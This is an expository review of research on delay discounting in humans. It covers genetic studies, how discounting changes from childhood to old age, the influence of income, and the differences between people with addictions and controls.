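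A study of older Americans shows how hard it is to separate discounting from education. *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting* (Fieder and Huber, 2026) used data on 5,693 people born between 1937 and 1940, from a long-running study of Wisconsin high-school graduates. Each person's polygenic score for discounting adds up their genetic variants, weighted by each variant's estimated effect on discounting in the 2018 study. This score accounted for about 4.5% of the variation in years of education, nearly as much as a score built to predict education, which accounted for about 5%.

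These results do not show that genes for impatience determine how long people stay in school. The two scores correlated at about −0.9, so they were almost the same score with the sign reversed. Fieder and Huber warn that overlapping samples and population structure can inflate such correlations. They also used scores that combine data on several related traits where available, and if the discounting score was one of them, it may have included information about education. The Wisconsin study never measured discounting, so nobody can check how well the score predicts discounting in that sample.

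### The genome studies of children

Two studies used data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which follows more than 11,000 American children. At about age 10 or 11, the children made hypothetical choices between a smaller sum immediately and $100 after a delay of six hours to five years.

*Genome-Wide Association Studies of Delay Discounting and Impulsive Personality Traits in Children* (Deng, Elsayed and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 5,548 children of European ancestry. The SNP heritability of discounting was 20%, twice the adult figure, but the standard error was 10 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from about 0 to 40%. No variant passed the genome-wide threshold. The closest, in the gene HECW2, had shown no association with discounting in the adult studies. The estimated genetic correlation between children's and adults' discounting was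 too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Polygenic scores gave clearer evidence that the genetic influences on discounting in children and adults partly overlap. Rabinowitz and colleagues calculated children's scores using Thorpe and colleagues' results from adults. Among 4,972 children of European ancestry, those with higher scores discounted more steeply, even after adjusting for household income. The score accounted for 0.3% of the variation in log k and 0.5% of the variation in a version of the area under the curve. Deng and colleagues found about the same, but the two studies share most of their children, so they don't independently confirm each other. An effect of 0.5% corresponds to a correlation of 0.07, which is far too weak to usefully predict how steeply an individual child discounts.

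Many of the children's answers were also inconsistent. Rabinowitz and colleagues flagged a child whenever the $100 gained more than $20 in value as the delay got longer, since discounting should lower its value. About two fifths of the children of European ancestry did this at least once. Without them, no genetic score predicted discounting after correction for the number of tests. The discounting score's estimated effect on log k fell by only about a third, so its failure to predict was partly due to the smaller sample. The effect of a polygenic score for education fell almost to zero, so that score may have been predicting how consistently children answered rather than how patient they were.

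### Why twin and SNP estimates differ

The pooled twin estimate of heritability is 38%, and the best SNP estimate is about 10%. Geneticists call this kind of gap missing heritability, and Kettlewell and colleagues name insufficient sample size as its main explanation. Small samples explain why researchers find so few individual variants, but they can't explain the low SNP estimate, which combines all the variants at once and fell slightly when the discounting sample grew almost sixfold.

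A better explanation is that twin studies capture the effects of rare variants, because identical twins share every variant, while SNP heritability covers only common variants and those inherited with them. Kettlewell and colleagues cite research on height and body mass index in which sequencing whole genomes to include rare variants closed most of the gap. This hasn't been done for discounting, so nobody knows how much rare variants matter for patience.

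The twin estimates could also be too high. Dominance, interactions between genes, and more similar treatment of identical twins would all inflate Falconer's estimate without adding to SNP heritability. Kettlewell and colleagues cite a review that concluded such problems are unlikely to explain much of the gap for behavioral traits. But they found no genetic effect on discounting themselves, which is more reason for doubt about this trait.

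Noise in the questionnaire explains little of the gap between the twin and SNP estimates. If the questionnaire's reliability is 0.83, as in Strickland and colleagues' two-year study, correcting for noise raises the SNP estimate only from 9.85% to about 12%, and the same correction would raise the twin estimate too. A bigger problem is that the twin estimate of 38% and the SNP estimate of 10% don't measure quite the same quantity, because they come from different people and tests. Many of the twins were teenagers, and some of them chose between real sums of money. The 23andMe participants were adults answering hypothetical questions, and Thorpe and colleagues note that 23andMe participants tend to be older, richer and more educated than the general population.

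### Ancestry, social position and mechanism

Thorpe and colleagues included only people with at least 97% European ancestry. Polygenic scores from one population usually predict less well in others, partly because the variants that are inherited together differ between populations. Thorpe and colleagues' score predicted none of the medical diagnoses they checked in 12,383 hospital patients of African ancestry. Rabinowitz and colleagues likewise found no significant association between polygenic scores and discounting among 1,769 children of African ancestry or 2,241 in a group they call Admixed American. But on one of their three measures, the estimated effect in these two groups was nearly as large as among the children of European ancestry, so it may have missed significance because the samples were smaller.

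Social position is a more serious concern. The genetic correlation between discounting and household income was −0.43. If some variants are more common in well-off families because of where their ancestors lived or whom they married, those variants will be associated with patience even if they do nothing in the brain. Thorpe and colleagues adjusted for broad ancestry, and a standard check showed little sign of such confounding (the intercept of their score regression was 1.01, where 1 is ideal). The check is much less informative about two other sources of confounding. People tend to marry partners with similar schooling, which can create genetic correlations between traits that share no biology. Parents' genes can also affect the home they provide, so a child may inherit a variant and grow up in circumstances that the same variant helped to create. Fieder and Huber raise this last possibility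 for their own results but couldn't test it, because they had no data on the parents' genes. Comparing siblings would largely solve the problem, because each child inherits one of a parent's two copies at random.

Even a perfect estimate of heritability would not show how genes affect people's answers, because heritability includes all genetic effects, however indirect. Genes could affect how strongly the brain responds to an immediate reward or how well someone pictures the future. They could also affect school grades and therefore salary, so that one person needs the $55 today and another doesn't.

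Such routes can be indirect. In the medical records of 66,917 hospital patients of European ancestry, Thorpe and colleagues found that the discounting score was associated with 212 of 1,318 diagnoses, including type 2 diabetes and heart disease. When they adjusted for tobacco use disorder, the associations with psychiatric disorders disappeared and those with circulatory disease weakened, so smoking may explain much of both sets of associations.

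Thorpe and colleagues also listed 93 genes that might be involved. One, SULT1A1, codes for an enzyme that cells in a dish produce in response to dopamine, a chemical messenger important for learning from reward. This hints at a role for dopamine, but the gene is also linked to body weight and intelligence. In an analysis that matched variants to genes in particular kinds of brain cell, the results were spread almost evenly across dopamine neurons, cortical neurons, other neurons grown from stem cells, and astrocytes, which are support cells.

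## Comparing age groups from childhood to old age

A person's genes stay the same for life, but their discount rate could still change with age. Green, Fry and Myerson (1994) made one of the first comparisons across the life span in *Discounting of Delayed Rewards*. They offered hypothetical money to children, young adults and older adults, and found that the children discounted most steeply and the older adults least steeply. From this they predicted that self-control increases throughout life. Later research supports the prediction fairly well up to about age 17, but much less well in adulthood.

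### Younger and older teenagers

Lee, de Groot and colleagues (2013), in *Age and educational track influence adolescent discounting of delayed rewards*, offered 622 Dutch pupils aged 12 to 17 choices between €5 to €45 now and €50 after a week, a month or six months. The sum at which a pupil switched to the immediate money was roughly what the delayed €50 was worth to them. All the pupils were in the two highest tracks of Dutch secondary school. The lower of these prepares pupils for vocational higher education and the higher for research universities.

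| What €50 was worth after a delay of | Lower track, age 12–13 | Lower track, age 16–17 | Higher track, age 12–13 | Higher track, age 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | €39.05 | €43.86 | €44.32 | €44.66 |
| One month | €26.53 | €34.53 | €36.32 | €38.13 |
| Six months | €14.23 | €18.61 | €21.48 | €27.47 |

With delays of a week or a month, younger pupils discounted more steeply than older ones only in the lower track. With a delay of six months, the oldest pupils were more patient than the youngest, and this difference didn't depend on the track. The design of the task may partly explain the one-week result. The highest immediate offer was €45, and the youngest pupils in the higher track already valued the delayed €50 at about €44, so older pupils had almost no room to score higher. This limit can't explain the one-month result, where the same group averaged about €36.

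Track made more difference than age. The youngest pupils in the higher track had a larger average area under the curve (0.62) than the oldest pupils in the lower track (0.58). Changes of track could also distort the age comparison. If pupils who struggle in the higher track move down, the lower track will gain relatively patient pupils over the years and look more patient with age, even if no pupil becomes more patient. Lee and colleagues tested each pupil only once, so they couldn't check this.

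Lee and colleagues followed up a 2009 study by Steinberg and others, in which people aged 13 and under discounted more steeply than those aged 16 and over, with 14- and 15-year-olds in between. That study found no differences between the ages of 17 and 30.

The pattern is different when people have to sit through the delay. Scheres, Tontsch and colleagues (2014) used a task with real waiting and real rewards in *Temporal reward discounting in children, adolescents, and emerging adults*. The teenagers chose to wait more often than the children or the 18- and 19-year-olds. The researchers suggest that the teenagers may have been especially keen to win as much as possible. The study had only 28 teenagers, so the result needs repeating, but it fits the earlier evidence that willingness to sit through a wait is partly separate from patience about postponed money.

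### Following the same teenagers

Studies that retest the same teenagers disagree about whether the average discount rate falls. In *Longitudinal Associations Among Socioeconomic Status, Delay Discounting, and Substance Use in Adolescence* (2024), Peviani, Clinchard and colleagues tested 167 American adolescents every year from about age 14 to 17. Their mean log k fell every year, from −4.58 to −5.65, a total drop of about 0.4 standard deviations. The typical half-value delay therefore rose from about 98 days to 284.

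Peviani and colleagues also describe a study by Klein and others that followed people aged 9 to 23 for ten years and found that discounting fell during adolescence and then levelled off. The retest studies of teenagers described earlier also found modest falls over two years. But Peviani and colleagues cite two studies that found that average discounting stayed stable, one between the ages of 15 and 20 and the other in 13- to 15-year-olds followed for six years.

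The largest study is Dali, Poulton and colleagues (2025), *Trajectories of delay discounting and smoking from adolescence to young adulthood*. It followed 1,668 young people in four European countries, who answered the 27-item Monetary Choice Questionnaire at 14, 16, 18 and 22, and found no evidence that discounting changed on average. The estimated trend in log k was 2.50, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.78 to 6.78. This is weak evidence that discounting stayed the same, because the interval is wide enough to include a fall like the one Peviani and colleagues found. The model also used smoking and sex to predict each person's trend, so 2.50 is the expected trend when those predictors are zero, not a simple average.

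Discounting seems more likely than not to fall during the teens, but the size and timing of the fall are uncertain. If most of it happened before 15, that would explain why the study that began at 15 missed it. But an early fall wouldn't explain the stable average in the study that began at 13, or why Peviani and colleagues saw the largest yearly drop between 16 and 17. Some of the fall may also be a practice effect, since these teenagers answered similar questions several times.

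### What might be maturing

The usual explanation is that two brain systems develop at different speeds. Regions deep in the brain that respond to reward mature early, while the prefrontal cortex, which people use to plan and restrain themselves, may keep developing into the mid-twenties. Teenagers would then feel a strong pull towards immediate rewards before they had an adult's ability to resist them.

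This explanation doesn't fit the age trend perfectly. Lee and colleagues say that sensitivity to reward peaks in adolescence. If so, we might expect discounting to peak then too, but it is usually steepest in children and the youngest teenagers. The explanation can account for this only if self-control improves fast enough to outweigh the rising sensitivity to reward.

Brain scans give the theory some support. *Strength of Structural and Functional Frontostriatal Connectivity Predicts Self-Control* describes work by van den Bos and others on the striatum, a deep brain region involved in reward. People with stronger connections between the striatum and the side of the prefrontal cortex tended to be more patient, while people with stronger connections between the striatum and other deep regions tended to be less patient. *Individual differences in functional brain connectivity predict temporal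 discounting preference* (Anandakumar, Mills and colleagues, 2018) also reports a link between discounting and brain connectivity around the start of adolescence. The evidence on the striatum itself is mixed. *Temporal discounting for self and friends in adolescence* found signs that teenagers' impatience comes from sensitivity to immediate rewards, but notes that other research failed to find this, or linked activity in the striatum to patient choices in very impatient people.

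Much of this evidence is weak because so much changes between 12 and 17 that almost any measure of brain development will correlate with almost any behavior that also changes with age. It would be more informative to scan the same teenagers repeatedly and see whether those whose connections change most also show the largest changes in discounting. Some of the links with brain structure that Lee and colleagues review didn't depend on age, so they may reflect lasting differences between people.

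Another possibility is that teenagers become better at thinking about the future. Göllner, Ballhausen and colleagues (2018), in *Delay of Gratification, Delay Discounting and their Associations with Age*, tested two versions of this idea in 96 people in Switzerland, aged 9 to 101. The first was episodic future thinking, the ability to vividly imagine specific events in one's own future. The children described imagined events in less detail than the adults did, but this ability had almost no correlation with discounting (−0.06). The second was future time perspective, measured by a questionnaire on how positively people think about their future and plan for it. People who scored higher on it tended to discount less steeply (a correlation of −0.17), but the children scored about the same as young and middle-aged adults. Neither measure explains why the children discounted more steeply, although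 with 96 people the study could easily have missed a modest link.

Lee and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that a month seems shorter to older teenagers because they have lived through more long waits. They point out that this doesn't explain why the change happens during adolescence in particular.

### Whether adult patience follows a U-shaped curve

Some researchers believe that people discount steeply in youth, least steeply in middle age and steeply again in old age. One argument for this pattern is that young adults' lives are unsettled and old people may not live to collect a delayed reward, while middle-aged people are more secure. Göllner and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Read and Read that found this pattern in people aged 19 to 89.

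In Göllner and colleagues' own data, average discounting looks U-shaped across age groups. The typical half-value delay was about 200 days at ages 9 to 14, a year at 18 to 25, 400 days at 35 to 55, 130 days at 65 to 80, and 100 days in the oldest group. But no group had more than 25 people, and after correction for multiple comparisons the only significant difference was between the middle-aged and oldest groups. A U-shaped curve accounted for 9.1% of the variation in log k and a straight line for 4.3%. Göllner and colleagues concluded that the two fits didn't differ significantly because their confidence intervals overlapped, but that test is too strict. The usual test of whether a curve improves on a straight line, calculated from their figures, gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the study is slightly better evidence for a curve than they concluded. However, part of the curve comes from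 the children, and young and middle-aged adults hardly differed.

Three meta-analyses have combined results from the much larger literature: Seaman, Abiodun and colleagues (2022), *Temporal discounting across adulthood*; Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2023), *Aging and Economic Preferences*; and *Age Effects on Delay Discounting across the Lifespan* (2023).

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Correlation of age with discounting | Test for a curve |
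|---|---|---|---|
| Seaman and colleagues | 37 studies of adults, 104,737 people | −0.068 (−0.170 to 0.035) | Little support, from 12 data sets |
| Bagaïni and colleagues | 125 effect sizes from adults, 115,496 people | −0.04 (−0.07 to −0.01) | None |
| *Age Effects on Delay Discounting across the Lifespan* | 178 effect sizes, ages 6.7 to 83.1 | −0.059 | U-shaped, lowest at about 50 |

All three found that older people discount slightly less steeply on average. Bagaïni and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is reliably smaller than the smallest one that matters in practice. They set that threshold at a correlation of 0.1, and the correlation they found, −0.04, was clearly weaker. If log k varies as much as it did among Garofalo and colleagues' Italian volunteers, a correlation of −0.04 means that k falls by about a quarter between the ages of 20 and 80.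 By comparison, discount rates among those volunteers differed more than a hundredfold.

The first studies of age and delay discounting were misleading. According to Bagaïni and colleagues, the 1994 comparison by Green and colleagues found a correlation of −0.72 between age and discounting among adults, while the next study, in 2002, found a correlation of 0.30, in the opposite direction. No later pooled estimate came near the 1994 figure.

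The disagreement about the curve is harder to settle. Bagaïni and colleagues used straight-line correlations or compared only the youngest and oldest groups, so they would have missed a U. They also built on Seaman and colleagues' list of studies, so the two small averages don't independently confirm each other. The meta-analysis that found a U included children. If discounting falls steeply in childhood and then stays flat through adulthood, fitting a parabola can produce a U, because a parabola that goes down has to come up again. A second method, applied to 58 of the effects, also put the lowest point at around 50, which makes it less likely that the U came from fitting a parabola. But Seaman and colleagues had the individual scores from 12 samples of adults, which is the most direct way to look for a curve, and they found little sign of one. If adult discounting follows a U, it is probably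 a shallow one.

These results are a problem for socioemotional selectivity theory, which holds that people turn from future goals to present ones as they sense that less time remains. The theory seems to predict that older people discount more steeply. It may hold better for experiences than for money. Shavit, Anderson and Carstensen (2023), in *Older Age Is Associated with Temporal Discounting of Time Use*, tested 120 people aged 22 to 96 and found that age was related to how they discounted the use of their time, but not to how they discounted money. Another theory holds that the brain's dopamine system declines with age, so immediate rewards become less tempting. This correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but doesn't explain why the effect on choices about money is so small.

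The age difference may also depend on the length of the delay. Pillai (2022) found that older people among 288 adults discounted less steeply than younger ones for delays of up to a year, but about equally for delays of five and ten years. One possible reason is that older people are less likely to live long enough to receive a payment due in ten years. However, Lu and Loeckenhoff (2024), in *Age Differences in the Temporal Patterns of Self-Continuity and Temporal Discounting*, also used delays of up to ten years and found lower values of k in older people. Seaman and colleagues found no effect of delay length across studies.

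### Income and the buffering hypothesis

Discounting can vary with age in some groups even when the average age difference is close to zero. *Age-related differences in delay discounting* (2024), an earlier study by Wan and colleagues, compared people aged 35 to 50 with people aged 65 to 80. The younger group discounted more steeply among people with household incomes below $50,000, but the two age groups didn't differ among those with incomes above $80,000.

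Wan and colleagues explain this with what they call the buffering hypothesis. A shortage of money causes stress, which makes people discount more steeply. People also tend to become more emotionally stable with age, so the same shortage distresses an older person less. Poor people should therefore become more patient as they age, while people with plenty of money have little of this stress at any age. In the 2024 study, the age difference in the lower-income group disappeared after statistical adjustment for distress, as the hypothesis predicts.

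In June 2026, Wan and colleagues published a larger test, with the 596 American adults aged 20 to 80 who did the adjusting-amount task described earlier. Among adults under 35, income had almost no correlation with the area under the curve (0.07), perhaps because many young adults get help from their parents. Among those 35 and older, the correlation was 0.27. In this older group, discounting was shallower at older ages among people with lower and middle incomes (both p < 0.001), but there was no significant trend among people with higher incomes (p = 0.54).

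This isn't enough to show that the age trend depends on income, because an effect can be significant at one income level and not at another even if its true size is the same at both. A direct test of whether the effect of age changes with income gave a p-value of 0.072, which is suggestive at best. Only 26 of the people aged 65 to 80 had household incomes above $80,000, so the study had limited information about rich older people.

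The data on distress fit the hypothesis less well. Older people did report less anxiety and depression (age and distress correlated at −0.31), but distress correlated at only −0.06 with the area under the curve. When Wan and colleagues added distress to their model, the estimated effect of age went from 0.43 to 0.46. If lower distress were the reason older people discounted less, that estimate should have shrunk. Wan and colleagues suggest that a general questionnaire on anxiety and depression may miss the specific stress of being short of money. That is possible, but the questionnaire could have supported the hypothesis and did not.

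The results by education also make it harder to explain the age trend by money troubles. Discounting became shallower with age among college graduates (p < 0.001) but not among people with less education (p = 0.82), and the difference between the groups was itself significant. If money troubles drove the trend, it should probably be stronger among people without degrees, who tend to earn less.

Related studies have mixed results. Ning (2024), in *Age-Related Differences in the Discounting of Combination Outcomes*, studied choices in which an immediate gain came with a later loss, and found that distress was associated with steeper discounting only in middle-aged people with low incomes, as the hypothesis would predict. But Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2025), in *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed monetary losses*, found age differences in the discounting of losses only at higher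 incomes. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in the meta-analysis *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, found that acute stress had no effect on discounting. This removes one kind of support for the hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because brief stress in a laboratory is very different from years of money worries.

Wan and colleagues also cite an international comparison by Burro and others (2022) as evidence that income matters. The difference it found was in the opposite direction, with patience falling with age among the poor but not among the rich. For now, the link between income and discounting after 35 is much better supported than the buffering explanation or any particular account of how income alters the effect of age.

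### Growing up with less

Income also has a weak link with discounting in childhood. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of environmental disadvantage* (Felton, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 articles on people under 18. Across 11 samples, family income had a correlation of −0.10 with discounting (95% confidence interval −0.12 to −0.08), so children from poorer families discounted slightly more steeply. Income accounts for about 1% of the variation in discounting. The studies had similar results, but there were signs that studies with weaker results had gone unpublished, so the true correlation may be even smaller.

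Children whose parents had a substance use disorder also discounted more steeply than other children, with a standardised mean difference of 0.32. The average child in this group was more impatient than about 63% of the other children.

Felton and colleagues think direct experience of instability matters more than family income. In the one study of a specifically poor population, physical punishment, harsh parenting and neglect each correlated with steeper discounting at about 0.25. Chaos at home correlated at 0.27 with discounting a year later, but an earlier year of the same project showed no significant link. The ranking of causes is tentative because most of these larger figures come from one or two samples, and small studies tend to overestimate the effects they detect.

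The direction of causation is clearer for the childhood correlation than for the adult one. Patience may lead adults to stay in school or save, and so raise their income, which means the adult correlation of 0.27 could reflect causation in either direction. A ten-year-old's patience is very unlikely to have affected the family's income. However, as in the genome studies, parents' genes could influence both the family's income and the child's impatience, and Felton and colleagues note that none of the studies they reviewed accounted for this.

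### Age, birth cohort and survival

All 37 studies in Seaman and colleagues' meta-analysis were cross-sectional, meaning they compared people of different ages at one time. A 75-year-old in Wan and colleagues' study was born around 1950 and a 35-year-old around 1990, so they grew up with different schooling, inflation and job prospects. If people born around 1950 have always been more patient than those born around 1990, discounting will appear to fall with age even if no one becomes more patient as they get older.

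Income can distort the comparison in either direction. Retired people often have low incomes but own a house and have savings, so a retired couple on $45,000 may be under much less financial pressure than a 40-year-old couple with the same income, a mortgage and children. Adjusting for income doesn't remove that difference.

Old people are also the survivors of a larger group. Suppose half of all 40-year-olds are patient, half are impatient, and nobody changes. If 80% of the patient people and 60% of the impatient ones live to 80, then 57% of the 80-year-olds will be patient. Some such selection is likely, since steep discounting is associated with smoking and other health risks. Health also affects who volunteers for studies. *Association of cognition with temporal discounting in community based older persons* found steeper discounting in older people with lower cognitive function, even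 though none of them had dementia. A study that attracts mostly sharp, healthy 80-year-olds will therefore overestimate how patient people that age are.

A longitudinal study compares people with their own earlier scores, so differences in birth year, childhood and genes can't be mistaken for change. It can also show whether the people who drop out or die were already more impatient at the start. However, practice at the task and historical events can still affect the scores. If people discount more steeply at 60 than they did at 50, the cause could be ageing or ten years of rising prices. Researchers can partly separate the two by following several birth cohorts at once and comparing, say, people who were 50 in 2016 with people who were 50 in 2026. The separation is never complete and always requires an assumption about at least one of age, calendar year and year of birth, because any two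 of them determine the third.

Klein and others used a similar design for ages 9 to 23. In adults, Strickland and colleagues found almost no change in the average over two years, but that is too short to test for an effect of ageing, because k would fall by only about 1% at the rate implied by Bagaïni and colleagues' correlation.

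## Comparing people with addictions with controls

Adults of different ages discount at similar rates on average, but people with and without addictions differ more. Most of the evidence comes from case-control studies, in which researchers give the same discounting test to a group with an addiction and a comparison group. These studies measure the gap between the groups but can't show what causes it.

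### What the meta-analyses found

*Delayed reward discounting and addictive behavior* (MacKillop, Amlung and colleagues, 2011) combined 64 comparisons from 46 studies. The overall standardised mean difference (d) was only 0.15, because a few very large surveys, which measured discounting with one to three questions, outweighed the other studies. Without those surveys, d was 0.58 across 57 comparisons covering 3,329 people. It was 0.61 where the addiction group had a clinically significant problem, and 0.45 where the group had a milder one, such as heavy drinking without a diagnosis.

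MacKillop and colleagues suggest that the surveys found little because they asked too few questions to measure discounting well. That is probably only part of the reason. Noise alone could reduce 0.45 to the surveys' 0.13 only if the short measures had less than a tenth of the reliability of the longer ones. The surveys also compared groups that differed less. One compared daily drinkers with everyone who drank less often.

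Small studies tended to find larger gaps, which suggests that some small studies with weak results were never published. MacKillop and colleagues estimated the missing results with a standard method and included them, which lowered the clinical figure from 0.61 to 0.46.

| Clinical group | Comparisons | d | d after adjustment for missing studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulants | 6 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
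| Gambling | 6 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Opioids | 3 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Tobacco | 11 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Mixed groups | 9 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Alcohol | 9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Cannabis | 1 | 0.20 | not estimated |
| All clinical groups | 45 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

The ranking is uncertain, since the differences between the addictions could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The estimates are also less precise than one would expect from the number of comparisons, because some studies supplied more than one. For example, a study of 29 drinkers supplied three of the nine alcohol comparisons, one for each reward size on the questionnaire.

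*Steep delay discounting and addictive behavior* (Amlung, Vedelago and colleagues, 2017) pooled studies that correlated discounting with how much people used or how severe their addiction was. The correlation was 0.14, so discounting accounted for about 2% of the variation. It was stronger for severity than for the quantity or frequency of use. A d of 0.61 between two groups of equal size corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29, twice as large. Some of this difference is expected, because case-control studies compare patients with healthy people and leave out most people in between, which makes the association look stronger than it would in the whole population.

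*Delay Discounting in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions* (2021) combined 28 comparisons of gamblers with controls and found a difference of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.04), close to the 0.79 that MacKillop and colleagues had calculated earlier from six comparisons. For internet gaming disorder the difference was 0.89, but it fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 when one study was removed (the abstract and the text give slightly different figures). For excessive internet or smartphone use the difference was 0.16, and the confidence interval included zero.

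Community samples show smaller gaps. *Evaluation of delay discounting as a transdiagnostic research domain criteria indicator* (Levitt, Oshri and colleagues, 2023) gave 1,388 adults, mostly not in treatment, the 27-item Monetary Choice Questionnaire and screening questionnaires for likely disorders. After adjustment for age and income, people who screened positive for problems with tobacco, cannabis or other drugs discounted more steeply, but each of these problems accounted for at most 1.4% of the variation in discounting. People who screened positive for alcohol misuse didn't discount significantly more steeply.

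### How large a difference of 0.61 is

If log k follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a d of 0.61 means the two curves overlap by about 76%. A randomly chosen patient would discount more steeply than a randomly chosen control 67% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ. With the adjusted d of 0.46, the overlap is 82% and that probability is 63%.

Converting d into a ratio of discount rates also requires the standard deviation of ln k, the natural logarithm of k. Sloan, Sanches and colleagues (2023), in *Delay discounting and family history of psychopathology in children ages 9–11*, report a standard deviation of 2.3 among 4,364 American children who gave orderly answers. Garofalo and colleagues' Italian adults had almost the same spread, 2.27. The gap in ln k is then 0.61 × 2.3, or about 1.4, so the typical patient's discount rate would be e^1.4, or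 about four, times the typical control's. If a reward lost half its value in 44 days for the control, as it did for the average Italian volunteer, it would do so in 11 days for the patient.

The fourfold gap between the groups is small compared with the variation among controls, whose middle two thirds would cover a hundredfold range. The ratio falls to about 2.9 with the adjusted d of 0.46. It also depends heavily on the spread, and would be 2.5 with a d of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The 27-item questionnaire can produce a narrower spread than other tests because it can't record a k outside its range.

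*White matter signatures of addiction diverge across opioids, cannabis and nicotine* directly compares people dependent on each of these drugs with healthy controls. The opioid group's average ln k was 1.06 higher than the controls', which makes their typical discount rate about 2.9 times as high. The cannabis and nicotine groups didn't differ significantly from the controls.

### Studies that found no difference

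About a quarter of the comparisons that MacKillop and colleagues collected found no significant difference, and none found significantly steeper discounting in controls. This is roughly what one would expect if the difference is moderate and many studies are too small to detect it reliably. For example, *The Effects of Citalopram and Thalamic Dopamine D2/3 Receptor Availability on Decision-Making* found no difference between people with alcohol dependence and controls, but estimates that a study of its size would detect a true d of 0.5 only about 22% of the time.

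A larger study is harder to explain in this way. *Decomposing decision mechanisms in female substance use disorder* (Zhang, Kader and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 women at a rehabilitation center in Sichuan, most of whom had used methamphetamine or heroin, with 86 female university students. The patients chose immediate gains more often, but their estimated discount rates for gains were not reliably higher (p = 0.089). Their discount rates for losses were lower than the students'.

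The groups differed in more than drug use. The patients were five years older on average, and only 2% of them had a bachelor's degree. Less schooling usually goes along with steeper discounting, so this should have widened the gap between the groups. The way participants were paid may have narrowed it, because the students received cash after the delay they had chosen, while the patients received goods such as socks and tissues within a week at most and so gave up less by choosing to wait.

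The analysis is a bigger problem. The test for gains had 6,922 degrees of freedom but only 186 participants, so it seems to have treated many data points from one person as if they came from different people. That makes chance differences look significant, which casts doubt on the result for losses. The average ln k for gains, about 4.4, is also implausible, because it implies a k of about 80 per day, while the choices offered could only distinguish values between about 0.002 and 0.04. The study is therefore weak evidence against the pooled difference.

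### Whether steep discounting comes before drug use

Steep discounters may be more likely to start using drugs, since the pleasure comes at once and most of the harm comes later. Drug use may itself make people discount more steeply. Or something else, such as poverty or a genetic tendency, may lead to both.

Cohort studies can test whether steep discounting comes before addiction by measuring it in young people who haven't yet started using. The best evidence is on smoking. In Dali and colleagues' cohort of young Europeans, each one-unit rise in ln k raised the rate of moving from never smoking to occasional smoking by 7% (95% confidence interval 2% to 12%). A person with ten times another's discount rate would therefore take up occasional smoking at a rate about 17% higher.

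Dali and colleagues conclude that discounting predicts who starts smoking but may not predict who goes on to smoke daily. The data don't support such a sharp distinction. Steeper discounting was associated with an estimated 9% increase for the step from occasional to daily smoking, slightly larger than for starting, but with an interval from −1% to 21%. Among people who had smoked before but not in the past month, steeper discounters were more likely to start again, although the estimate was very imprecise.

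*Time-discounting and tobacco smoking*, a systematic review, describes an earlier cohort of 947 Americans aged 15 to 21. The odds of starting to smoke were 1.11 times as high for each additional standard deviation of discounting (interval 1.03 to 1.23). If two groups' discounting follows bell curves with the same spread and means d standard deviations apart, the odds of being in the higher group multiply by e^d for each standard deviation. An odds ratio of 1.11 then gives a d of about 0.10, compared with 0.57 for the smokers in MacKillop and colleagues' meta-analysis.

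The gap before people start smoking thus seems to be only about a fifth of the gap between established smokers and non-smokers. This comparison is rough, because many people who try cigarettes never become dependent, and those who do may have been less patient than other beginners from the start. If steep discounters also find it harder to quit, they will make up a growing share of the remaining smokers, and the gap will widen even if no one's discount rate changes. Dali and colleagues cite a study in which baseline discounting predicted who returned to smoking after abstaining.

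Steeper discounting also comes first in other addictions, as in the six-month study of teenagers and alcohol described earlier. In *Impulsive decision-making predicts the course of substance-related and addictive disorders*, steeper discounting at the start very probably predicted an increase in symptoms of substance use disorder a year later, although the effect was small. A stronger test of whether impatience causes drug use would be to make people more patient, for example through episodic future thinking, and see whether they use fewer drugs.

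### Whether drug use makes people less patient

If smoking steepened discounting, teenagers who smoked more should have become less patient over the years. Dali and colleagues found no sign of this, but their confidence intervals were wide enough to include a sizeable effect. They report that the study of the cohort of 947 also found no significant effect of smoking on later discounting.

Comparisons of people who smoke different amounts also give this explanation little support. Dali and colleagues cite one study in which light smokers discounted more steeply than non-smokers but about as steeply as heavy smokers, and another in which adolescents who were only experimenting with cigarettes discounted about as steeply as daily smokers. If each cigarette slightly reduced patience, heavy smokers should be clearly less patient than light ones. Amlung and colleagues found that discounting is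 more closely related to the severity of an addiction than to the amount consumed, which also counts against this explanation, though people may simply report their symptoms more accurately than their intake. According to *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, a dose of nicotine had no effect on the choices of non-smokers, which rules out an immediate effect of the drug but not a gradual one.

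Gamblers also differ from controls at least as much as people with most drug addictions do, even though gamblers needn't take any drug. A large gap therefore doesn't require a drug's chemical effect on the brain. Gambling could still steepen discounting in other ways, for instance by leaving people in debt and in need of money now.

If drug use makes people impatient, some users should become more patient after they stop. Dali and colleagues describe a study in which dependent smokers discounted more steeply than former smokers, occasional smokers and people who had never smoked. The last three groups didn't differ from one another. This fits with recovery after quitting, but it would also happen if patient smokers were more likely to quit. However, in a comparison included by MacKillop and colleagues, 27 abstinent heroin users still discounted more steeply than 44 controls. They may have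 been impatient before they used heroin, or heroin may have had a lasting effect.

Following the same people through treatment is more informative. *Problem Gambling and its Relation to Delayed Reward Discounting* (Haag, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which discount rates fell after treatment for smoking and for opioid use. It also analyzes a trial in which 345 people with gambling problems received either an online program or a self-help manual. People with a higher k had more severe problems, but the link was weak. A k higher by 0.08, one standard deviation at the start of the trial, was associated with a score about 0.75 points higher on a 27-point severity scale.

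The average k fell from 0.08 to 0.06 over six months as the gambling symptoms eased, so the half-value delay rose from about 12 days to 17. The online program reduced gambling more than the manual did, by 2.14 points on the severity scale after six months, but k fell about equally in both groups, and changes in discounting explained essentially none of the program's advantage. People who began with a lower k did not improve faster.

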